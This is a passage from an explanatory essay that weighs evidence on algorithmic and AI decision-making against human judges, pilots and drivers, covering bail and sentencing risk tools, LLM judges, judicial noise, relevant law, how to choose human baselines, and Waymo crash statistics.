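D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains which comparisons remain possible. If the judge released someone whom the algorithm would have jailed, researchers can see what happened. If the judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released, they can't tell which was right. Let *ℓ* be the cost of jailing someone needlessly, divided by the cost of wrongly releasing someone. With only one set of decisions to study, researchers can pin down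 the difference between the judge's and the algorithm's expected costs only to within a range of width

(1 + *ℓ*) × P(judge jails and algorithm releases)

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, 9.4% of all the cases that a judge decided without seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) ended in cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it. If both kinds of error count equally, the range of possible differences between the judge's and the PSA's error rates is 18.8 percentage points wide, so the actual difference could be large. Data from a second set of decisions can narrow the range but usually can't reduce it to a single value.

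### Whether the tools predict reoffending

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask separately whether a tool predicts reoffending, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges make better decisions when they have it. A tool can predict reoffending without doing so better than judges or improving their decisions. Even a tool that predicts better than judges makes no difference if they ignore it.

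Researchers usually measure a risk tool's errors by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. A typical tool therefore ranks about two in three such pairs correctly, which is clearly better than guessing but leaves a lot of doubt about any one person.

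The AUC alone does not show how often a high-risk label is right, because that also depends on the cut-off and on how common reoffending is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people will reoffend, and a tool with an AUC of about 0.7 flags 65% of them and 35% of the others as high-risk. It flags 130 people who will reoffend and 280 who will not, so more than two-thirds of its high-risk labels are wrong.

Accuracy alone can make a tool look better than it is. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, on Florida defendants, 11% of whom were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right just as often.

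COMPAS is also at the centre of the best-known dispute about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Florida defendants who had no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races.

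Both statements can be true. Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends, the tool flags a share *t* of those people, and a share *v* of its high-risk labels are correct. The share of non-reoffenders that it wrongly flags must then be

*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

A risk tool might flag 60% of the people who go on to reoffend and be right about 60% of the people it flags. It would then wrongly flag 40% of non-reoffenders in a group where half reoffend, but only about 13% in a group where a quarter do. An imperfect tool can't make all three percentages equal across groups that reoffend at different rates, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The measured reoffending rates may also be distorted, because arrests depend partly on where police look for crime.

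### Whether the tools predict better than people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to predict which defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant judged 50 real defendants from short descriptions giving five facts, such as age and number of earlier offences. Participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, so the tool seemed to offer little benefit.

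Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy for people, because participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every answer whether it was correct. Judges usually get little feedback and work from files full of distracting details. With 645 new participants, they first reproduced the original result (64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS). For violent crime, however, participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, compared with 89% for COMPAS.

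Extra information improved the statistical predictions but not the human ones. In one set of records, participants who received no feedback were also given details such as employment and drug use. The half of the offenders they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half according to an established tool, the LSI-R, contained 74%, and the figure for the researchers' own model was 80%. The participants were members of the public, so these results don't measure how well judges predict.

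Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with real judges in the bail study whose large simulated gains supporters of replacement often cite. They avoided much of the selective labels problem because courts had randomly assigned cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of defendants and strict ones 70%. Researchers can take the people the lenient judges released, whose later behaviour is on record, and simulate jailing those the model rates riskiest until only 70% of all the lenient judges' defendants remain free. Both groups of judges saw similar defendants, so if crime is lower among those who remain free than among the people the strict judges released, the model's selections were better. For defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

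The strict judges had jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, and often released high-risk people accused of something minor. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, probably because it kept their general policy but dropped their variation from one case to the next.

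Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model for bail decisions only where such mistakes occurred gave better results than judges alone. When the model replaced every human decision, whether results improved depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

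### Whether judges decide better with a tool

The Dane County trial was the first randomised field test of this question. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived and gave the judge the PSA printout only when the number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge could accept, modify or ignore the PSA's recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The judge's error rate did not change significantly, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

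They also estimated what would have happened without a judge. Both the PSA alone and Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, would have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was never clearly better. The data were interim and came from one county, and the language model was old.

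In a larger trial in Utah, the PSA was much more lenient than the judges, whereas in Wisconsin it was harsher than the judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four counties where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing. Without the PSA, judges imposed cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they had it. Each place has its own rules for turning the scores into recommendations, and judges differ too, so a result from one court may not hold in another. Whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a new crime.

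Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores in general, because a score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing. Cash bail might prevent one high-risk defendant from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and lead a third to commit one, perhaps because he loses his job. The same objection applies to prison, since a court cannot tell from a burglar's high score whether he is less likely to steal again after four years in prison than after two.

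Judges differ in how well they override algorithms. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported that about 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample had only 62 judges, but it suggests that "keep a human in the loop" is too vague a policy, because a court would need to know which humans improve on the tool.

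The best evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that always following it would have led to less imprisonment and shorter terms, with slightly more reoffending. In practice, judges showed the reverse of automation bias. They often departed from the tool's advice and relied on it less over time, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts.

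Some of those departures may have been improvements. Strict use of the tool would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to older defendants', because youth raises the risk score. If youth also reduces blame, judges who were lenient to the young were correcting the tool. But judges also departed from its advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, which is much harder to defend.

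The main example for parole is Pennsylvania's machine-learning tool. In a non-randomised study published in 2017, Richard Berk reported that the tool's forecasts left the overall release rate about the same but changed which prisoners the board released, and that rearrests appeared to fall. A 2019 review of 22 non-randomised studies of risk tools found lower odds of imprisonment and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

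### Language models as judges

Language models can read a case file and write a judgment, so in principle they could take over much more of a judge's work than a points score could. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions included a precedent for upholding the conviction and others a precedent for reversing it. The versions also differed in whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, which should not have affected the legal question.

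GPT-4o mostly followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. When precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. Law students who had done the same experiment behaved much like the model.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a second experiment, based on a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the other allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer every time, while 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time.

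Posner and Saran do not conclude that the judges were wrong in the other 48% of cases. In half of the scenarios the law was a flexible standard, and they think a judge could reasonably have reached either answer. Some judges may have mixed up the facts, and others may have wanted to avoid cutting an injured woman's compensation. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether bending a rule to avoid an unjust result is a failure of judging or part of the job. The experiment is a good measure of how often judges followed the expected rule, but it cannot settle that disagreement.

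Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but the older GPT-4.1 always followed the flexible standard rather than the fixed rule. Posner and Saran also cite tests in which some earlier models changed their answer to an identical legal question in up to half of the queries. The newest models seem to have largely overcome these problems on this task.

Neither experiment involved choosing a sentence, and in both the researchers could define the expected answer in advance. A real court also has lawyers trying to influence the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 model configurations as judges to see how far advocates can sway them. If lawyers found a style of argument that reliably swayed a widely used model, they could use it in every court that used the model.

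### The "Noise" argument

The most serious objection to human sentencing does not require anyone to know the right sentence. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, an average error in one direction, from noise, unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They use a standard formula for the average squared error:

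error = bias² + noise²

Measuring bias requires the right answer. To measure noise, researchers only have to give several people the same case.

In a study published in 1981, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases. They unanimously chose prison in only three. The average term was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Some of the variation arose because some judges were harsher overall, and about as much arose because individual judges were unusually harsh or lenient towards particular kinds of case. The study predates the federal sentencing guidelines, and the judges saw only short descriptions, so the results may not apply to today's courts.

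*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that individual judges often follow consistent rules, but these rules differ between judges and lead to different outcomes in similar cases. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that favourable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and more common again after a meal break, along with a rebuttal that attributes much of this pattern to the order of the cases.

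Some of this variation is defensible, because judges hold different values and a democracy tolerates such differences. It is still hard on a burglar who serves four extra years because he was assigned the harsher judge.

Replacing judges is only one way to reduce noise. In the 1981 study, the standard deviation between judges looking at the same case was about 3.4 years. If the court averaged terms chosen independently by three judges, the standard deviation would fall to 3.4/√3, or about two years. Clearer guidelines would also help, and software could flag unusually long or short sentences for review. A single model would remove almost all the noise, but it could also replace scattered human errors with a common-cause failure, such as giving every burglar twice the term he deserved.

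### Four arguments for a human decision

According to the argument from accountability, the state owes anyone it imprisons a decision that somebody answers for. Answering for a decision means being able to explain it, defend it and suffer some consequence if it was indefensible. An AI system can produce an explanation but can't lose its office or reputation, so a person has to decide.

Human judges often fall short of this ideal. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and their written reasons may leave out what influenced them. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but Posner and Saran note that none mentioned it. Officials could also answer for a machine's decisions, as a company's managers answer for its products. Still, an official who adopts a thousand sentences at once can hardly explain each one, and a judge who only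 signs what the machine proposes will take the blame for decisions they didn't control. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to a person who has the real power and the time to change it.

A second argument for keeping judges is that a hearing can reveal facts that matter to a sentence but that a form would miss, such as the way a defendant speaks about his victim. The defendant is entitled to put those facts to someone who can understand them and change their mind. The reply is that hearings also let in irrelevant impressions. Judges may respond to a defendant's manner or accent, and Angelova's unsuccessful judges had extra information but used it badly. In Utah, the first bail decision involved no hearing, so replacing the judge would not remove one. The argument is stronger at sentencing, partly because a fair hearing has value even when it doesn't change the result. A language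 model could read or listen to everything the defendant said, but many people would not consider the defendant to have been heard.

The argument from contestability rules out secret tools but not a published score, and it also counts against a judge whose real reasons stay hidden. Its premises are that a defendant must be able to challenge the grounds for his sentence, and that he can't do so if a secret or incomprehensible model produced it. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes this "black-box problem" as a major concern. But a defence lawyer can recalculate a PSA score by hand, and can rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether the result changes, which isn't possible with a judge. With a large language model, a lawyer could test many changes and still not know why the model gave its answer.

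The last argument is for mercy. General rules sometimes produce a sentence that is lawful but too harsh for the person in court, such as a mother who stole to feed her children. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so someone must have discretion to go below the usual punishment. But discretion also allows favouritism. A judge may find it easier to pity a defendant who resembles her own son, and the racial gap in Virginia suggests that defendants do not receive leniency equally. Courts could keep this discretion but limit the favouritism by requiring judges to give reasons for every departure and publishing how often each judge departs, and for whom.

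None of these arguments depends on judges predicting better than machines, and all of them are compatible with a tool that supplies a forecast or flags an unusual sentence. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner expects judges to use AI increasingly behind the scenes, but he wants a person to decide close cases so that others can dispute the decision.

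### What the law allows

The leading American case began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and his probation report included high COMPAS scores. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the use of group statistics had denied him an individual sentence.

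In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors;
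- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its owners must keep monitoring and updating it as populations change;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

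These warnings are accurate, but they don't help a judge check a particular score. In Skitka's flight experiments, telling people to verify the machine's instructions had no significant effect. Having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score might help more. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people assessing legal testimony were more accurate when they decided before seeing wrong AI advice.

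The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside this category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. The preamble, which creates no duty by itself, adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them.

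These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind. Since February 2025, a separate ban has covered systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

An Italian law of 2025 reserves for judges all decisions on interpreting the law, assessing evidence and issuing rulings. China's Supreme People's Court, which has promoted AI in courts for years, said in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges and that its results are only for reference. A 2025 Virginia law requires humans to make decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and lets defendants challenge an AI tool's recommendation. It gives them no similar way to challenge the pattern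 Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia, where judges' departures from a tool's advice left Black defendants with longer sentences.

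## Whether "better than the average human" is the right test

Virginia's rule that people must decide sentences could do harm if a machine would make fewer mistakes. So could rules that keep pilots in cockpits and operators in control rooms. Supporters of substitution argue as follows:

1. The AI makes fewer errors than the average person at the same task.
2. People who check or overrule the AI add more errors than they remove.
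3. Removing people from the decision therefore reduces harm.

Both premises are sometimes true. Some models beat judges at predicting who will miss court, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, adding a person to an AI that outperformed that person made the results worse on average. But the conclusion also depends on the AI replacing an average person working alone, and on its errors being no more harmful than that person's.

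Companies often use a shorter version that starts from accident statistics. The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft* (2022) describes a white paper by Wisk, a developer of pilotless air taxis backed by Boeing. Wisk cites a finding that human error causes around 80% of aircraft accidents, and argues that autonomous systems will help eliminate these errors. America's road safety agency used a similar figure, 94% of serious car crashes, to promote self-driving cars. The agency removed the figure from its website in January 2022, partly under pressure from the head of the National Transportation Safety Board.

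These percentages can't show that removing people would help, because they cover only accidents. The share would still be 80% if pilots prevented a thousand accidents for each one they caused. The percentages also don't measure how many new accidents a machine would cause.

### Four human baselines

"Better than a human" can mean at least four things.

| Human baseline | On the road | In air traffic control |
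|---|---|---|
| Average individual | All drivers, including drunk and distracted ones | A member of the public after brief instruction |
| Qualified expert | A sober, attentive professional driver | A licensed controller working alone |
| Best practitioner | The driver with the best record | The controller whom colleagues would choose for the worst storm |
| Whole checked team | The driver with automatic braking and an alert passenger | The controller, the conflict alarm, the pilots and TCAS |

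The right baseline is whoever would make the decision if the AI did not. On the road, this is usually an ordinary driver with nobody checking, so the average individual is a reasonable choice. In air traffic control, it is a licensed controller, so the average adult is the wrong comparison. If an AI replaces only the controller, regulators can compare it with a licensed controller, provided the alarm, the pilots and TCAS catch its errors as well as they caught the controller's. If the AI also replaces some of those checks, regulators have to compare it with the whole team.

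A team of average people who check one another may make far fewer errors than the best of them alone, so beating the best practitioner may not be the strictest test. Luck may also explain much of the best practitioner's record. If 100 equally good controllers each make 500 decisions and get 1% wrong on average, the best of them will probably have made no more than one error, compared with an average of five. Testers therefore need to choose the best person on one set of cases and measure that person's error rate on another.

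Researchers who compare AI with people often leave out details that a reader needs to judge the result. For example, people who had only ten seconds and a small screen would be easy to beat. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends training the human participants and paying them better, since developers put a lot of effort into improving the AI.

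*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. This baseline suits the paper's aim of measuring how close AI comes to general human ability. It would be a poor baseline for a reactor control room, because those adults would not understand most of the gauges.

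### A million decisions

Suppose, using invented figures, that an organisation makes a million decisions a year. Its staff get 1% of them wrong, and a second check catches 95% of those errors, leaving 500. An AI would get 0.4% wrong, or 4,000. That is fewer than the 10,000 errors staff make before the check but eight times as many as remain after it, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

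| Arrangement | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no check | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
| People with a check | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| AI, no check | 4,000 | None | 4,000 |
| AI with the same check | 4,000 | 95% | 200 |
| AI with a weaker check | 4,000 | 80% | 800 |

The AI makes 60% fewer errors than the average person. But if the organisation installs the AI and drops the check, errors rise from 500 to 4,000. If the organisation keeps the check and the check works as well as before, errors fall to 200.

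The last row shows what happens if checkers come to rely on the AI and catch only 80% of its errors. The new arrangement is then worse than the old one, although the AI is still much better than the people it replaced. To find the catch rate *c* at which the two are equally good, set the errors left by the AI equal to the 500 left by the checked team:

4,000 × (1 − *c*) = 500

This gives *c* = 87.5%. More generally, if people make errors at rate *h*, the check catches a share *k* of them, and the AI makes errors at rate *a*, the break-even catch rate is

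*c* = 1 − *h*(1 − *k*)/*a*

As the AI improves, the check can be weaker. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the break-even catch rate is 50%. At 0.05%, the AI alone does as well as the old team did with its check. That is 20 times as reliable as the average person, so an AI only slightly better than average is far from reliable enough to work without a check.

Checkers may catch a smaller share of mistakes even if nobody becomes complacent. They learned to spot human mistakes, such as two digits in the wrong order, and an AI's mistakes may look more plausible. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict when a more complex model will fail.

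The table leaves out correct answers that the checker wrongly changes. If he changes 0.4% of the AI's correct answers, he adds about 4,000 errors and removes 3,800. If he changes the same share of the staff's correct answers, the AI working alone makes fewer errors than either checked arrangement. An organisation that wants to keep its human check therefore has to measure how many correct answers the checker changes as well as how many errors he catches.

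### What an average leaves out

A misspelt name and a mid-air collision count as one error each in an error rate. Suppose that one in 1,000 human errors would be disastrous if nobody caught it, compared with one in 100 AI errors. In a million decisions, people would then make 10 disastrous errors and the AI would make 40. The 95% check would let through an average of 0.5 of the human ones and two of the AI's. The AI would therefore leave fewer errors in total (200 instead of 500) but four times as many disastrous ones. To match the old team's 0.5, the check would have to catch 98.75% of the AI's disastrous errors.

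This can also favour the machine if its errors are frequent but trivial. Either way, as Navaie argues, average performance is a poor summary when most of the harm comes from a few extreme cases.

An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a new road sign. Typically, about one of them will misread it. If 1,000 cars instead share a program that has a one in 1,000 chance of misreading the sign in all of them, the average number of errors is the same, but there are almost always no errors, and occasionally every car misreads the sign at once.

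Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The staff could handle scattered requests, but so many cars asked at once that some waited in the road and added to the congestion.

Shared software also has an advantage. Once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every car, whereas each new generation of human drivers has to learn not to text at the wheel. Whether this advantage outweighs the disadvantage depends on how much damage the fault does before someone finds it.

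Finally, an average applies only to the mix of cases that produced it. The AI in the example could reach its 0.4% by getting 0.2% of ordinary cases and 10% of unusual ones wrong, if only 2% of cases are unusual. If people get 1% of both kinds wrong, the AI does worse than they do once unusual cases exceed about 8% of the total, as they might in a bad storm season.

### Rescues that nobody records

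During the Second World War, analysts planning armour for Allied aircraft mapped the bullet holes on planes that had returned, and at first wanted to protect the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that a plane could survive being hit in these places, and that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) use this story to explain a gap in aviation data. Investigators study the few flights that go wrong in great detail, but hardly anyone collects data on what pilots and controllers do to keep the others safe.

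This gap matters for the substitution argument because a machine that replaces pilots would have to match their rescues and also avoid their errors. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, warns that conclusions drawn only from rare failures can mislead, because those failures don't represent what people do at work.

NASA researchers have tried to show how large the gap might be. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, combined three figures. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, pilots intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, and a decade of Boeing data gives the worldwide number of jet flights and accidents. From 2007 to 2016, there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. The number of interventions for each accident involving human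 error is therefore about

0.20 × 629,000 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

A NASA team presented this result as a "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) and concluded that "pilots cause safety every day". The article appeared in the magazine of ALPA, America's largest pilots' union, which campaigns against smaller crews.

The 20% figure is the weakest. It comes from a 2013 report by a joint FAA and industry working group, which used data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The observers noted malfunctions as a "threat" on 20% of flights, which doesn't mean the aircraft would have crashed without the pilots. Many of the faults may have needed only a routine checklist. Holbrook and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing the malfunctions on the same flights as "requiring flight crew intervention".

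The comparison is also lopsided because it counts every intervention but only errors that contributed to an accident. It leaves out the many other pilot errors that a colleague or a warning system catches. Software could also carry out some of the checklists itself, so the alternative to a pilot is no longer an aircraft that ignores the fault.

A more useful figure would be the share of interventions that prevented an accident. If that share is one in 1,000, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for every one that human error contributed to. If it is one in a million, human error contributed to about six accidents for every one that pilots prevented. Nobody has measured this share, so the NASA figure can't show that pilots do more good than harm, but it does show that accident reports alone aren't enough to tell.

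The working group's other evidence is mixed. The group examined 20 serious incidents that did not become accidents, and in more than half of them the crew successfully dealt with a malfunction. But more than 60% of the 26 accidents it examined involved an error in flying by hand, and in about a quarter the pilots were overconfident in the automation. The group chose events that involved control of the flight path, so these shares don't apply to accidents in general.

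Holbrook and colleagues found in interviews that pilots and tower controllers did not report routine rescues because they saw adapting to small disturbances as part of the job. In flight data, the researchers could see pilots slowing early to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. They also cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4% of the flights fully followed the published height and route on arrival. Some of the deviations may have been mistakes, and others sensible responses to a storm or a slower aircraft ahead. Until someone works out which are which, a developer who trains an AI to follow the published procedure can't know whether it will remove errors or useful adjustments.

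Engineers could find out by running the AI in the background on ordinary flights, with no control over the aircraft. Each time a pilot intervened, they could compare the pilot's action with the one the AI would have taken. They could also identify problems that the pilot missed and the AI would have acted on.

### How reliable human drivers are

People can look extremely reliable if one counts all the small decisions they get right. In 2022 Alyssa Vance estimated that human drivers make a fatal mistake about once in 10 billion decisions, based on roughly one US traffic death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions a mile. A very good AI model at the time might have got three in 100,000 answers wrong, which made it look about 300,000 times less reliable than a driver.

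Vance presented these as rough figures, and they depend heavily on two assumptions. Nobody knows how many decisions a driver makes in a mile, and with ten instead of 100 the estimate becomes one in a billion. The comparison also counts only deaths for humans but errors of every kind for the AI. Most driving errors kill nobody, because the road is clear, another driver brakes or an airbag inflates. So the estimate describes the whole road system, including its layers of protection.

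People look less reliable if we count crashes instead of deaths. According to Waymo, American police reports for 2022 recorded about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. On Vance's assumption of 100 decisions a mile, that is one crash in about 30 million decisions, roughly 300 times the rate of fatal mistakes. People are still impressively reliable by this measure, but a test has to compare the same outcome for people and machines, which is now possible with robotaxis.

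### The cost of waiting for near-perfect machines

If a machine is safer than the people now doing a job, each year spent waiting for it to be perfect allows errors that it would have prevented. Deaths from those errors matter as much as deaths caused by a machine, though they rarely make the news.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND tried to estimate the harm from waiting for safer self-driving cars in their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that they used a model to compare 500 scenarios for how soon the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve. One policy allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average American driver, while the others required them to be 75% or 90% safer.

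According to a passage from the report in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in every scenario in the long term. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, an estimate that RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* also gives. Earlier use prevents some deaths at once and also lets the cars improve sooner.

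The model can't show that a particular car is 10% safer. A regulator who approves a car that is actually 10% more dangerous increases deaths instead of reducing them, and it takes a lot of driving to tell the two cars apart. But the report counters the view that waiting is always the cautious choice.

The evidence since then supports Kalra and Groves. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company compares their crashes with those of human drivers.

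| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures cover all passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, so they include drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because roughly one in three injury crashes goes unreported to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

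The methods come from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo's later figures apply the same methods to nearly five times as many miles.

In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar result in an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the self-driving companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This addressed the reporting problem without raising the human figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

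The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars crashed 4% more often than people, although the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes were worth reporting, and only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met their standard. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The results are therefore good evidence about Waymo's cars but very little evidence about self-driving cars in general.

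The evidence also compares Waymo with the average driver, not an expert. In some of its simulations, Waymo uses an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger as a baseline, but nobody records how many miles drivers like this cover, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Even so, the gap looks too large for drunk and distracted drivers alone to explain. If leaving them out halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower.

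Deaths are harder to assess. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the 3/*T* rule would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

Human supervision would not obviously have made these cars safer. IIHS points out that supervision is monotonous in cars that steer and brake but need a driver to watch constantly, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. This is an example of premise 2 of the substitution argument, and it is a good reason not to put a human supervisor behind the wheel of every robotaxi.

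### Why the argument is weaker for reactors

RAND's reasoning is strongest for tasks that people now do badly, such as driving. American drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year. Airlines and nuclear plants kill very few, so waiting another year to replace their staff with AI would cause few extra deaths. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing executive, said in 2017 that carmakers had to do better than 40,000 road deaths a year, while "we have to be as good as zero".

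Road data also accumulate much faster. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes by now, but they had about 180, a difference large enough to be clear without subtle statistics. Suppose an AI operator were meant to halve the risk of core damage from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 20,000. By the same 3/*T* rule, showing this would take 60,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 136 years of operation by all of the world's roughly 440 reactors.

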